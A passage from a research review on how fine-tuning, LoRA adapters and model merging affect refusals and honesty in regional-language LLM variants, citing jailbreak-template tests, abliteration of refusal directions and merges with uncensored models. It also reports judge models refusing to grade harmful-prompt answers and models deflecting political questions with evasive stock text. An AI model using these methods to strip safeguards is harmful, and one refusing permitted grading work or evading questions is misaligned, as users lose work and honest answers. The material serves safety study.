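The weaker setting still changed most of the results, so the stronger one cannot be the only cause. Hawkins and colleagues describe significant drift in all the variants at α/r = 2, but Llama's English compliance moved by only half a point after English training. In the English tests of Gemma and Llama, the stronger setting always produced more compliance, as expected if a larger update weakens refusal more. This did not hold in the training language, where Gemma's compliance in Hindi was about the same at both settings and Llama's was much lower at the stronger one.

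This check did not include Gemma-3-4B, so it is unclear how much of the fourfold rise in Portuguese would remain at α/r = 2. The researchers also used α/r = 2 in a smaller set of runs, which trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen models (8 and 14 billion parameters) in English and Hindi. Llama became more compliant in English, more so after training in English than in Hindi. The Qwen models became less compliant, by amounts that varied with the language. Larger models can therefore also become more compliant, but these runs covered only two languages and no large Gemma model.

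Changes in general ability explain little of this. Gemma-3-1B variants that scored higher on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used knowledge test, tended to comply more with harmful requests, while for Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose as scores fell. Gemma-3-1B also answered harmless requests about as often as before, even though its compliance with harmful ones rose sharply. Knowledge test scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a variant still refuses harmful requests.

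Ability tests help explain a fall in compliance. After training, Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones, so its apparent gain in safety may come from general damage to the model. When the researchers extended training to five passes, compliance often fell to zero, which they attributed to the models' abilities collapsing.

Hawkins and colleagues also looked inside the models. For each one, they computed a vector v in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, using 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts. They then measured how far training had moved it:

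Δv = v_after − v_before.

In five of the six models, English training moved the vector furthest but often left compliance closest to its original level. Smaller shifts, typical of training in other languages, came with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B and with more compliance in the Llama models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that model families resolve uncertainty differently after a small disturbance. That explanation is tentative because the distance a vector moves does not show whether a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

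### Safety lost and safety never acquired

Results from finished national models are harder to interpret than those of a controlled experiment, because their developers start from different checkpoints and use different data. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several such models, including two derived from Llama 3 8B: Typhoon, a Thai model from the company SCBX, and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, Sweden's national centre for applied AI.

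They wrote ten harmful requests, two on each of five topics: crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They then combined each request with 75 jailbreak templates from the GPTFuzzer collection, which gave 750 attempts per model. Llama 3 8B complied with 117 of them, Typhoon with 255 and the Nordic model with 531. Typhoon's rate was about 2.2 times Llama's and the Nordic model's was about 4.5 times, so the paper understates the Nordic model's rate when it describes both variants' rates as "approximately two to three times higher" than Llama's.

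Chae and colleagues present these figures as evidence that fine-tuning for local relevance can weaken safety. The figures show a loss only if each variant started with the safety training of the Llama model in the comparison. That model was Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety-trained release. The developers' pages show that the two variants have different histories.

| Model tested | How its developer built it | Unmodified requests fulfilled | Attempts with attack templates that succeeded |
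|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meta's safety-trained release | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon 1.5X 8B | Merge of a Thai model with Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | Nordic training of the pretrained Llama 3 8B, then instruction training | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |

The model tree on AI Sweden's *Llama-3-8B-instruct-q8-gguf* page traces the Nordic model back to Meta-Llama-3-8B, the pretrained release. AI Sweden first trained that model on Nordic text. AI Sweden says it then trained the model for 12 hours, making 1.5 passes through an instruction dataset created by members of its community. The Nordic model therefore never had the safety training that Meta gave Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its 70.8% figure shows how a national model can behave when its developer doesn't supply enough safety training, but it doesn't measure how well Meta's refusals survive training on Nordic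 text.

Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024), in *Llama-3-Typhoon-1.5X-8B-instruct*, describe making Typhoon 1.5X by merging an earlier Thai model, Typhoon 1.5 8B, with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used task arithmetic, which adds and scales task vectors. They found the upper layers most important for accurate Thai and weighted the earlier Thai model heavily there. The page for the instruction-tuned Typhoon 1.5, *Llama-3-Typhoon-1.5-8B*, lists its origin only as "Llama3-8B", which probably means the pretrained release. If so, Typhoon 1.5X gained some of Meta's safety training through the merge, much as a "chat vector" adds chat training to a local model.

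Typhoon's rate falls between those of the other two models, as one would expect if the merge had diluted Meta's safety training. Testing Typhoon 1.5, the model before the merge, would show whether merging made the Thai model safer. Typhoon's developers evaluated the merged model on exams, conversation and instruction-following, but not on whether it refuses dangerous requests.

The comparison is also less precise than it would be with 750 independent attempts, because all the attempts came from ten requests. If a model changed its response to one request under every template, its rate would move by ten points. Two requests could therefore account for the 18.4-point gap between Llama and Typhoon. Two of the ten asked for essays defending colonialism and slavery, which some developers might allow as historical argument. The Nordic model's gap of 55.2 points is too large to come from a couple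 of requests, and the model also fulfilled half of the unmodified requests.

Chae and colleagues used only one attack method, and models can respond very differently to unmodified requests. Qwen2-72B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, refused all ten unmodified requests but complied with 61.5% of the modified ones. Ministral-8B, which the French company Mistral AI built itself, complied with 73.6%, more than the Nordic model. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't show that a model was adapted from another developer's.

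Some regional developers do start from a safety-trained parent. According to its *Model Card*, NB-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model for Norwegian and English, builds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its developers then trained it on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains pairs of better and worse answers. Comparing this model with its parent in both languages would be a much better test of whether Norwegian adaptation preserves refusals.

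*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) found that SahabatAI, an Indonesian model from the Gemma 2 family, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of prompts in formal Indonesian, compared with 4.4% for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model of the same size. The gap is evidence of lost safety only if SahabatAI's developers started from the instruction-tuned release. But regional models are not always less safe than general ones. SeaLLMs-v3-7B, made for Southeast Asian languages, had an unsafe rate of 7.2%, lower than GPT-4o's 9.2%.

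### Adding safety examples in local languages

A developer can also use an adapter to improve safety. Azmi and colleagues compiled 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian by translating and localising existing safety questions and writing new ones about Indonesian society. They set aside 500 for testing and produced versions of these in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. GPT-4o wrote safe answers to the other 2,014 prompts, and these prompts and answers became the training set.

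They then trained a LoRA adapter for Sailor2-8B-Chat, a Southeast Asian model that had given the most unsafe answers of the ten models they tested. One pass through the formal Indonesian examples was enough to make its answers much safer.

| Test language | Unsafe answers before, of 500 | Unsafe answers after, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 |
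| Javanese | 196 | 45 |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 |

The model's safety in Javanese and Sundanese improved almost as much as in Indonesian, even though the adapter's training data contained neither language. A country with several related languages may therefore not need a full set of safety examples in each. The model's scores on six Indonesian benchmarks of knowledge, culture and reasoning changed by less than one percentage point.

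The gains varied by type of risk. Among the formal Indonesian prompts, unsafe answers about malicious uses such as illegal activity fell from 39 to 1, while those involving misinformation fell only from 33 to 15. Learning to refuse help with crimes may do little to make a model's factual answers more reliable, which matters if the model will describe a war or explain a law.

This test also defines "unsafe" broadly, to include answers that treat the supernatural as proven, favour one side of an unsettled historical dispute or support a region's separation from Indonesia. Some of these criteria are local norms that another country would not want to adopt, but the adapter also greatly reduced unsafe answers in the general categories.

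The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection and GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results. The researchers did not test adversarial prompts or over-refusal. Every training example paired a harmful prompt with a safe answer, so the model could have become too cautious without losing accuracy on the benchmarks. The experiment also does not show whether the adapter taught the model something new or restored behaviour that an earlier parent model had.

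*AfriGuard* trained models on a dataset that pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with useful answers, in English and ten African languages. The researchers used 46,306 examples, including additional English ones, and updated every weight in the models, so their results apply to full fine-tuning rather than adapters. They compared plain training on requests and answers with a structured version, in which the model first labelled a request safe or unsafe and named the type of risk.

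| Model and training | Safety score, African languages | Safety score, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, before | 50.5 | 70.5 | 39.4 |
| After plain training | 73.9 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| After structured training | 38.5 | 65.0 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, before | 50.3 | 78.4 | 35.3 |
| After plain training | 68.7 | 84.4 | 47.3 |
| After structured training | 66.4 | 84.5 | 46.0 |

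These scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Plain training made both models safer in English and in the African languages. The structured format helped Tiny Aya Earth but made AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, less safe than before. AfriqueQwen kept producing safety labels even when the instructions did not ask for them. Adding safety examples therefore does not guarantee a safer model, and their format can matter as much as their content. Plain training also lowered AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding from 58.2 to 47.8, a serious loss for a regional model.

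*AfriGuard* usefully separates refusals from answers that are too poor to help. It uses the term "incidental non-assistance" for an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent, incomplete, off topic or in the wrong language. The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did not count such answers as safe behaviour. Human reviewers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba answers agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels.

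Before training, the two models produced many of these useless answers in African languages. Plain training replaced many of them with proper refusals or suggestions of a safer alternative. A simple compliance rate could leave out much of this improvement, because garbled replies and clear refusals both count as non-compliance. The rate could even rise as a model learns a language better, if the model previously couldn't give a usable answer.

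### Why an English test can miss the change

Better language skills may explain part of Gemma-3-4B's fourfold rise in harmful help in Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues noted that the lower starting rates outside English could mean that training improved the models' answers in those languages. They would have needed to count refusals and poor answers separately, before and after training, to distinguish this from weaker refusals. The distinction hardly matters for users, because the variant gives more harmful help in Portuguese either way, and an English test would not reveal it.

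In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for text promoting a neo-Nazi organisation. After English training, it answered the English request by saying that such groups are extremist and illegal in most modern nations. After Portuguese training, it answered the Portuguese version by praising the networking and mentorship that members receive. Each condition gave the same result with all three random seeds.

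The one-matrix example of a refusal score suggests how this could happen. The adapter's effect on the score depends on Ax, the strength with which a request activates it, and an adapter trained on Portuguese may respond more strongly to Portuguese. Suppose Ax is 1 for a request in Portuguese and 0.3 for the same request in English, both with an original score of 1.0. With u·B = −0.2 and α/r = 8, the new scores are

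Portuguese: 1.0 − 8 × 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

English: 1.0 − 8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.52.

Requests in different languages may activate the adapters to different degrees, which could lead the model to comply in Portuguese and refuse in English. Hawkins and colleagues did not measure this activation. The explanation would also not cover every case, since Chinese training made a Llama model answer an English question about where to commit a murder.

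The parent model's refusals may also be weaker in the local language before any adaptation. In *AfriGuard*'s tests, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 76.0 in English and 32.2 in African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger commercial model from OpenAI, scored 98.8 and 96.7. The gap can therefore be small, but it is large in the kind of small open model that a government can run on its own servers.

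Testing only in English can make an adapted model look less safe than the original, even when it is safer in the languages it was adapted for. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B scored 8 points lower than the ordinary Qwen3.5 4B in English but 14.6 points higher in African languages. The two models may also differ in their instruction training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning African languages.

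Testing only in the national language leaves similar gaps. SahabatAI's rate of unsafe answers was 13.6% in formal Indonesian, 19.8% in colloquial Indonesian, 26.6% in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. Tests should also include English, because people can send English requests to a regional variant. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whichever language it was trained in, even when its compliance in that language did not rise.

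Testing in more languages also requires a judge model that will grade the answers. In *AfriGuard*'s trials, Claude Fable 5 rejected or failed to complete 71% of judgments on harmful prompts in African languages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 36%. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it failed on about 0.1%.

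## Merging whole models

Merging lets a regional developer reuse another model's instruction and safety training, as Typhoon's developers did with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each model that goes into a merge can strengthen or weaken the merged model's refusals.

### How the changes combine

In the one-matrix example, a model refuses a request when its score s = u·(Wx) is above 0, and the parent's score is 1.0. If τᵢ is the change that ingredient i makes to W, that ingredient alone shifts the score by dᵢ = u·(τᵢx). Adding the task vectors with coefficients λᵢ gives

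s′ = s + Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ.

The Portuguese adapter in the earlier example lowered the score by 1.6, to −0.6, so the model complied. Averaging that variant with its parent halves the drop and brings the score back up to 0.2, just enough for a refusal. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports a similar benefit in real models, where merging a fine-tuned model with the model it came from reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task.

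Averaging gives less protection against a very unsafe ingredient. Suppose two ingredients score 1.0 and a third, whose refusals someone deliberately removed, scores −3.0. Their average is −0.33, so the merge complies even though two of its three ingredients refuse. Small shifts can also accumulate when a developer adds task vectors at full strength. Two variants that each shift by −0.6 still refuse, scoring 0.4, but adding both changes to the parent gives −0.2. Ingredients that each pass safety tests can therefore form an unsafe merge, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) also found.

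Merging models with equal coefficients doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because fine-tuning may have changed one model's weights much more than another's. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale. They merged the two with equal coefficients, using four different merging rules. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, close to the refusal model's 88%. However, they graded at most 12.9% of medical requests correctly, compared with 77% for the grading model and 25% for random guessing.

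The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as grading training had. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, grading still collapsed under three of the four rules, so the difference in the amount of data does not fully explain the collapse. A regional variant could have the opposite imbalance. Long training on local text may change the weights much more than a short round of safety training does, and merging the two models equally could then lose the refusals.

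The simple sum also leaves out interactions between layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weight matrices from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. Refusals transferred mainly through the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, but their effects did not simply add up. Copying a selected subset of the blocks gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than copying all of them. The formula shows which way an ingredient is likely to shift the merged model, but a developer still has to test the result.

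### Unsafe ingredients and safety-trained ones

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that merging a misaligned model with safety-trained ones can make the result unsafe. It measured this with fixed prompts and an automatic guard, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues generated synthetic safety data and used it to tune each merge.

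Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* that merging can also make a model safer. They started from an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that its developers had not optimised for safety. They trained one copy only on safety examples and another only on general requests, then merged the two. For comparison, they trained a single model on a mixture of both, with about 15% safety examples. They tested the models in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, with GPT-4 as the judge.

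The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers relative to the parent, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over the parent's. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with fine-tuning on example answers and once with DPO.

| Model | Fine-tuning: fewer harmful answers | Fine-tuning: answers preferred | DPO: fewer harmful answers | DPO: answers preferred |
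|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mixed data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Trained on safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Merged by averaging | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| Merged by DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues report that TIES cut harm by 10.4% compared with mixing the data. That figure is the difference in percentage points between two DPO models' reductions relative to the parent, 65.1% for the TIES merge and 54.7% for the mixed-data model. For every 100 harmful answers from the parent, the TIES merge gave about 35 and the mixed-data model about 45, so the merge gave nearly a quarter fewer than the mixed-data model. TIES also made ordinary answers worse. SLERP gave the best balance, beating the mixed-data model on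 both harm and ordinary answers in both versions of the experiment.

The advantage of TIES depended on the training method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the TIES merge was 11.4 points worse on harm than the mixed-data model, and the four merges were on average 4.6 points worse. The unmerged DPO model trained only on safety data did better than the TIES merge on both measures. Results also varied by language. With DPO, TIES improved safety in Russian by 15 points over the mixed-data model, while averaging made safety in English about 25 points worse.

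Aakanksha and colleagues then tested a set-up closer to a family of regional variants. They trained a separate model for each of the six languages, with the same proportions of safety and general data, and merged the six with TIES. Compared with one model trained on all six languages, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6% and improved general performance by up to 3.8%. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better than merging all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general performance, so the languages may interfere with one another. National teams could in principle train their own models and then merge them, but every model merged in this experiment had been trained on safety examples in its own language.

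The parent had no special safety training, so these experiments show that merging can combine newly trained safety with other abilities, but not whether it preserves refusals a parent already has. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that merging in the weight changes from alignment training made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance safer, with little or no loss on specialist tests.

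### Merging local-language models

Microsoft researchers have used merging to build models for Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and Māori. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, trained the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 on local and English text and then on instructions. They merged each resulting local model E with Google's instruction-tuned version:

θ = θ_pretrained + α(θ_instruct − θ_pretrained) + β(E − θ_pretrained).

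For Chichewa they set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6, which makes the merged model a weighted average of the two trained models. They chose the values that gave the best average ability in Chichewa and English, and did not consider safety scores.

Before merging, the local models were much worse than Google's on English tests of toxicity and social bias. The Chichewa model with 4 billion weights scored 42.5 on ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher is better, compared with 81.5 for Google's model. Merging raised its score to 77.6. On RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better, merging lowered its score from 4.79 to 1.44, still about four times Google's 0.35. The Māori models and the larger Chichewa model followed much the same pattern.

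The local models came from pretrained releases that had never had Google's safety training, so the merge added that training at less than full strength. Zamir and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as retaining the safety of Google's model. None of the three tests measures refusals of dangerous requests, and all three are in English. Zamir and colleagues caution that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

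Diluting safety training made other models less safe too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which is mainly about calibration, merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back towards their pretrained versions. Toxicity scores worsened until they reached roughly the pretrained models' level. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. But a merge could be less safe if it kept the ability to answer questions and lost many of its refusals, because it would then give more usable harmful help than a model that only continues text.

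Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tested a broader range of harmful requests in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They trained models for these languages from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and trained an English safety model from each parent on 2,000 examples. For each layer, they compared how much safety training and language training had changed the weights, as a share of each model's total change. They took the layer from whichever model had the clearly larger share, and averaged the two layers when the shares were similar.

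| Language | Llama: language model | Llama: merged with safety model | Qwen: language model | Qwen: merged with safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 57.9% | 12.8% | 44.6% | 6.4% |
| Bengali | 50.0% | 31.2% | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Swahili | 58.5% | 48.8% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Telugu | 49.3% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 45.5% |

The table shows the share of answers that one automatic judge, based on Gemma 3 27B, labelled unsafe. This share fell sharply in Korean with both parents, but it did not fall in Swahili with Qwen. This is because safety training had not made the Qwen safety model itself any safer in Swahili. The training cut unsafe answers in English from 21.9% to 1.9% but slightly increased them in Swahili.

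The size of the Swahili problem is uncertain because the judges' results differed so much. The Gemma judge labelled 72.9% of the original Qwen model's Swahili answers unsafe, while a second judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled only 27.2% unsafe. Merging brought no improvement under either judge. An English safety ingredient may therefore do little for a language that the parent handles poorly, and the developer may need safety examples in that language.

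### A comparison of 120 merges

Ma and colleagues compared the effects of merging in harmless and unsafe components, using SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark released in August 2026. The parent models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They separately merged two components into each parent: a LoRA adapter trained on mathematics, and an uncensored version of the same parent, whose makers had removed the refusals. They tested each pairing with four merging rules and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, which gave 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 merges.

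Each merge received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. An answer counted as compliance only if two automatic judges both labelled it harmful. The table gives compliance rates for the merges made by task arithmetic.

| Parent | Parent alone | Maths, λ = 0.2 | Maths, λ = 0.6 | Maths, λ = 1.0 | Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | Uncensored, λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
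| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

The uncensored ingredient raised compliance more as its coefficient grew, much as the toy formula predicts. The maths ingredient left compliance in Qwen and Llama below their starting rates, but this is largely a scoring artefact. Most of the drop came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The two judges had counted many answers to these requests as harmful, although HarmBench's own check found no verbatim copying in those that Ma and colleagues rescored. Learning mathematics therefore probably did not make these models more cautious.

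Merging the harmless maths model into Mistral raised compliance by almost 17 points, as much as merging in the uncensored one did at full strength. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the parent's weak safety training. A model that complies with half of all harmful requests probably refuses many of the others only narrowly, so a small shift can make it comply with those too.

With the same parent, ingredient and coefficient, the four merging rules produced compliance rates within 3.5 points of one another. Some similarity is expected because each merge had only one ingredient. With a single task vector, weighted averaging and task arithmetic are the same formula, and TIES has no conflicting changes to resolve. The choice of rule made a much larger difference when Aakanksha and colleagues merged two models.

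These results are consistent if a merge's safety depends on both the parent model and what is added to it. Hammoud and colleagues added an unsafe model and got an unsafe merge. Aakanksha and colleagues added safety training to a parent that had little of it, and most of their DPO merges were safer than a model trained on mixed data. Adding a narrow, harmless skill has little effect on the safety of a parent that firmly refuses harmful requests, but it can substantially reduce the safety of one that doesn't.

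Merging in an adapter trained on harmless data can still weaken the safety of a parent model that refuses more harmful requests. When Ma and colleagues merged an adapter trained on Alpaca's general instructions into Qwen, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 20% to 28%. The training data of a regional variant is more like these general instructions than like mathematics. SkillSafe-Bench's design includes multilingual ingredients, but Ma and colleagues have not yet tested them.

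### Merges that pass a static test

HarmBench's requests are a static test because every model receives the same prompts as written. Ma and colleagues also tested 50 of the requests with an automated search that adjusts each prompt to make the model being tested comply. Qwen's maths merge at λ = 0.6 fulfilled 10% of the 50 requests as written and 28% after the search. The same Llama merge fulfilled 6% as written and 12% after the search. A longer search raised Qwen's rate to 40% but left Llama's at 12%. Mistral already complied with most of the requests and did no worse on average.

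In another test, the researchers put each request to the model in six versions, using known jailbreak templates, and scored the answer that appeared to refuse least. They also ran this test on three more parent models. The table gives compliance rates before and after merging in the maths ingredient at λ = 0.6.

| Parent | As written: parent | As written: merge | With templates: parent | With templates: merge |
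|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10.0% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.7% | not reported | 22–24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

In the static test, which used requests as written, Gemma-2-9B looked the safest of all the models, but it complied with about six in ten requests when they were put into templates. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, looked less safe in the static test but resisted the templates. A low compliance rate in the static test is therefore poor evidence that a merge will resist a determined user.

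Most of this weakness came from the parents. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B complied with the templates slightly more often before merging than after. Qwen2.5-14B may be an exception, since its rate rose from 54% to 70%, but that is only eight more requests out of 50. An unsafe model in the merge can remove most of the resistance that a parent does have. Merging an uncensored model into Phi-4-mini raised its compliance with the templates from 16% to 72%.

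The template test is only loosely adaptive, because its wording does not change in response to the model. In a further check on the Qwen merge, a single template produced 74% compliance, slightly more than the best of all six. A fixed list that included a few disguised requests would have exposed much of the weakness. The automated search raised Gemma's compliance only to 4%, while templates raised it to 60%, so a developer who ran only the search would have judged that merge safe.

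### Predicting the damage from the weights

Ma and colleagues also looked for a way to identify dangerous ingredients before merging them. They started with an "abliterated" version of each parent, whose makers had erased the refusal direction from its weights. Subtracting its weights from the parent's leaves a safety vector:

τ_safe = θ_parent − θ_abliterated.

In the rank-one edit by Arditi and colleagues, this difference is r̂(r̂ᵀW) for each edited matrix, and all its columns point along the refusal direction r̂. Real abliterated models are not always this simple, so Ma and colleagues kept up to eight main directions per layer. They then measured how much of an ingredient's task vector τ lies along them:

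overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²,

where P keeps only the part of τ that lies along the safety directions. For example, a change with a component of 3 along those directions and 4 at right angles to them has an overlap of 9/25, or 0.36.

Adapters for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had overlaps of about 0.001, while the uncensored ingredient had an overlap of about 0.99. The second figure is high partly because the model used to find the directions was made with the same recipe. Across six public uncensored or abliterated versions of Qwen, overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. Five of the six complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests, and two of those five had overlaps as low as the mathematics adapter's.

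An ingredient can weaken refusal even when its task vector has a low overlap with the refusal direction r̂. If the task vector is large, even a small fraction of its length along r̂ can shift the score considerably. The ingredient might also change how early layers represent a request, so that later layers produce a weaker refusal signal even though their own weights hardly move along r̂. Ma and colleagues did not establish which of these happens.

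They also tried removing the overlapping part of an ingredient before merging it. With the matching uncensored model, this cut Qwen's compliance from 46% to 18%, about the parent's rate, without lowering its mathematics score. SafeMERGE, which cancels an ingredient's changes to whole layers, did about equally well. But one uncensored ingredient, whose makers had trained it to comply, had an overlap of only 0.001, and removing the overlapping part only reduced the merge's compliance from 47% to 45%. Testing that ingredient directly would have revealed the danger, since it complied with 63% of harmful requests before merging.

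## Honesty and factual balance in regional variants

A model's compliance rate on harmful requests does not measure whether its other answers are true. A regional variant could match the model it is built on in every refusal test and still give users a distorted account of a war or a law.

A test that looks only for refusals can count evasive responses as answers. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English questions, mostly about Chinese politics, that DeepSeek-R1 would not answer properly. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Only 2.7% of its responses to these questions were refusals. The other 97.3% were stock passages, typically favourable to China, that avoided the question.

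A low compliance rate can also reflect politics instead of safety, even if it looks like caution on a safety test. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, even though such claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documentation.

### Four properties to measure

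Honesty in a regional variant has at least four parts, and a change to the weights can improve one while damaging another.

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's statements that are true. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives answers with 60% confidence and gets about 60% of them right is well calibrated, although it is often wrong.

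A model treats contested facts evenly when it applies the same standard of evidence whichever country, party or language is involved. Claims with weaker evidence should get less weight, so a model that presents a documented massacre and its denial as equally plausible has failed. One way to measure even treatment is to keep a request fixed and change only the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) did this with ten models and found that the Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse when an activity concerned China than when the setting was foreign or fictional. OpenAI's rule that localisation may not change facts partly concerns even treatment.

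A variant may have to omit material to comply with local law. If it tells users that an answer leaves something out, they can look elsewhere. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, when models did not comply with a request, they shifted from open refusal towards deflection if the language was Chinese, which makes the restriction harder to notice.

Whether a variant inherits a restriction also depends on where the restriction is applied. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A filter like that affects only the provider's own service, whereas a restriction in the weights can pass to every downloaded copy and every variant built from it.

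A very small amount of training data can put such a restriction into a model's weights. *R1dacted* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of DeepSeek-R1's evasive answers about Taiwan. The model then evaded 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan and became more evasive on other Chinese political topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed roughly the same, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change. A regional developer who trains on another model's answers could copy its evasions by accident.

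### An audit of Ukrainian and Russian variants

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested whether a model adapted for one side of a conflict favours that side's account. They used Gemma 3 12B and three variants built on it. Lapa and INSAIT's MamayLM are for Ukrainian, and Saiga is for Russian.

The test used ten narratives that Russia has used to justify the war, including the claims that Ukrainians and Russians are one people, that the United States organised the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 as a coup, and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Each prompt presented the factual position (Position A) and the Russian narrative (Position B) and asked the model to divide 100% between them. A higher figure for Position A meant more resistance to disinformation.

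Each question came in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats. The structured format was an instruction to act as a neutral historian, then list and rank the arguments for each side without balancing them artificially. The conversational format was a request for about three sentences on each position. Four models, ten narratives, three languages and two formats gave 240 scores. The models ran without a system prompt and always output the most probable next token.

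The table gives the average support for the factual position when the researchers used structured prompts in Russian.

| Model | Intended language | Support for factual position | Difference from Gemma, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | General | 70.0% | – |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% | −19.5 |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% | +7.5 |
| Saiga | Russian | 78.0% | +8.0 |

Lapa gave the Russian narrative more than half of the probability on six of the ten questions. Its lowest scores for the factual position were 30%, on Euromaidan and on the supposed Nazi regime in Ukraine. Saiga gave the factual position 95% on the Nazi regime question. Both models listed much the same facts in their answers to that question, such as the far right's poor election results, but Saiga labelled the opposing arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate historical counterarguments. Both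 answers could have passed a check of individual facts, even though they led the reader to opposite conclusions.

Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian-oriented model resists Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model resists it most. Only Lapa supports the first claim, because MamayLM was also built for Ukraine and scored well above Gemma. The second claim depends on Saiga's half-point lead over MamayLM. The results do show that a variant's intended audience is a poor guide to how it will treat that audience's history.

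### Language, prompt format and training text

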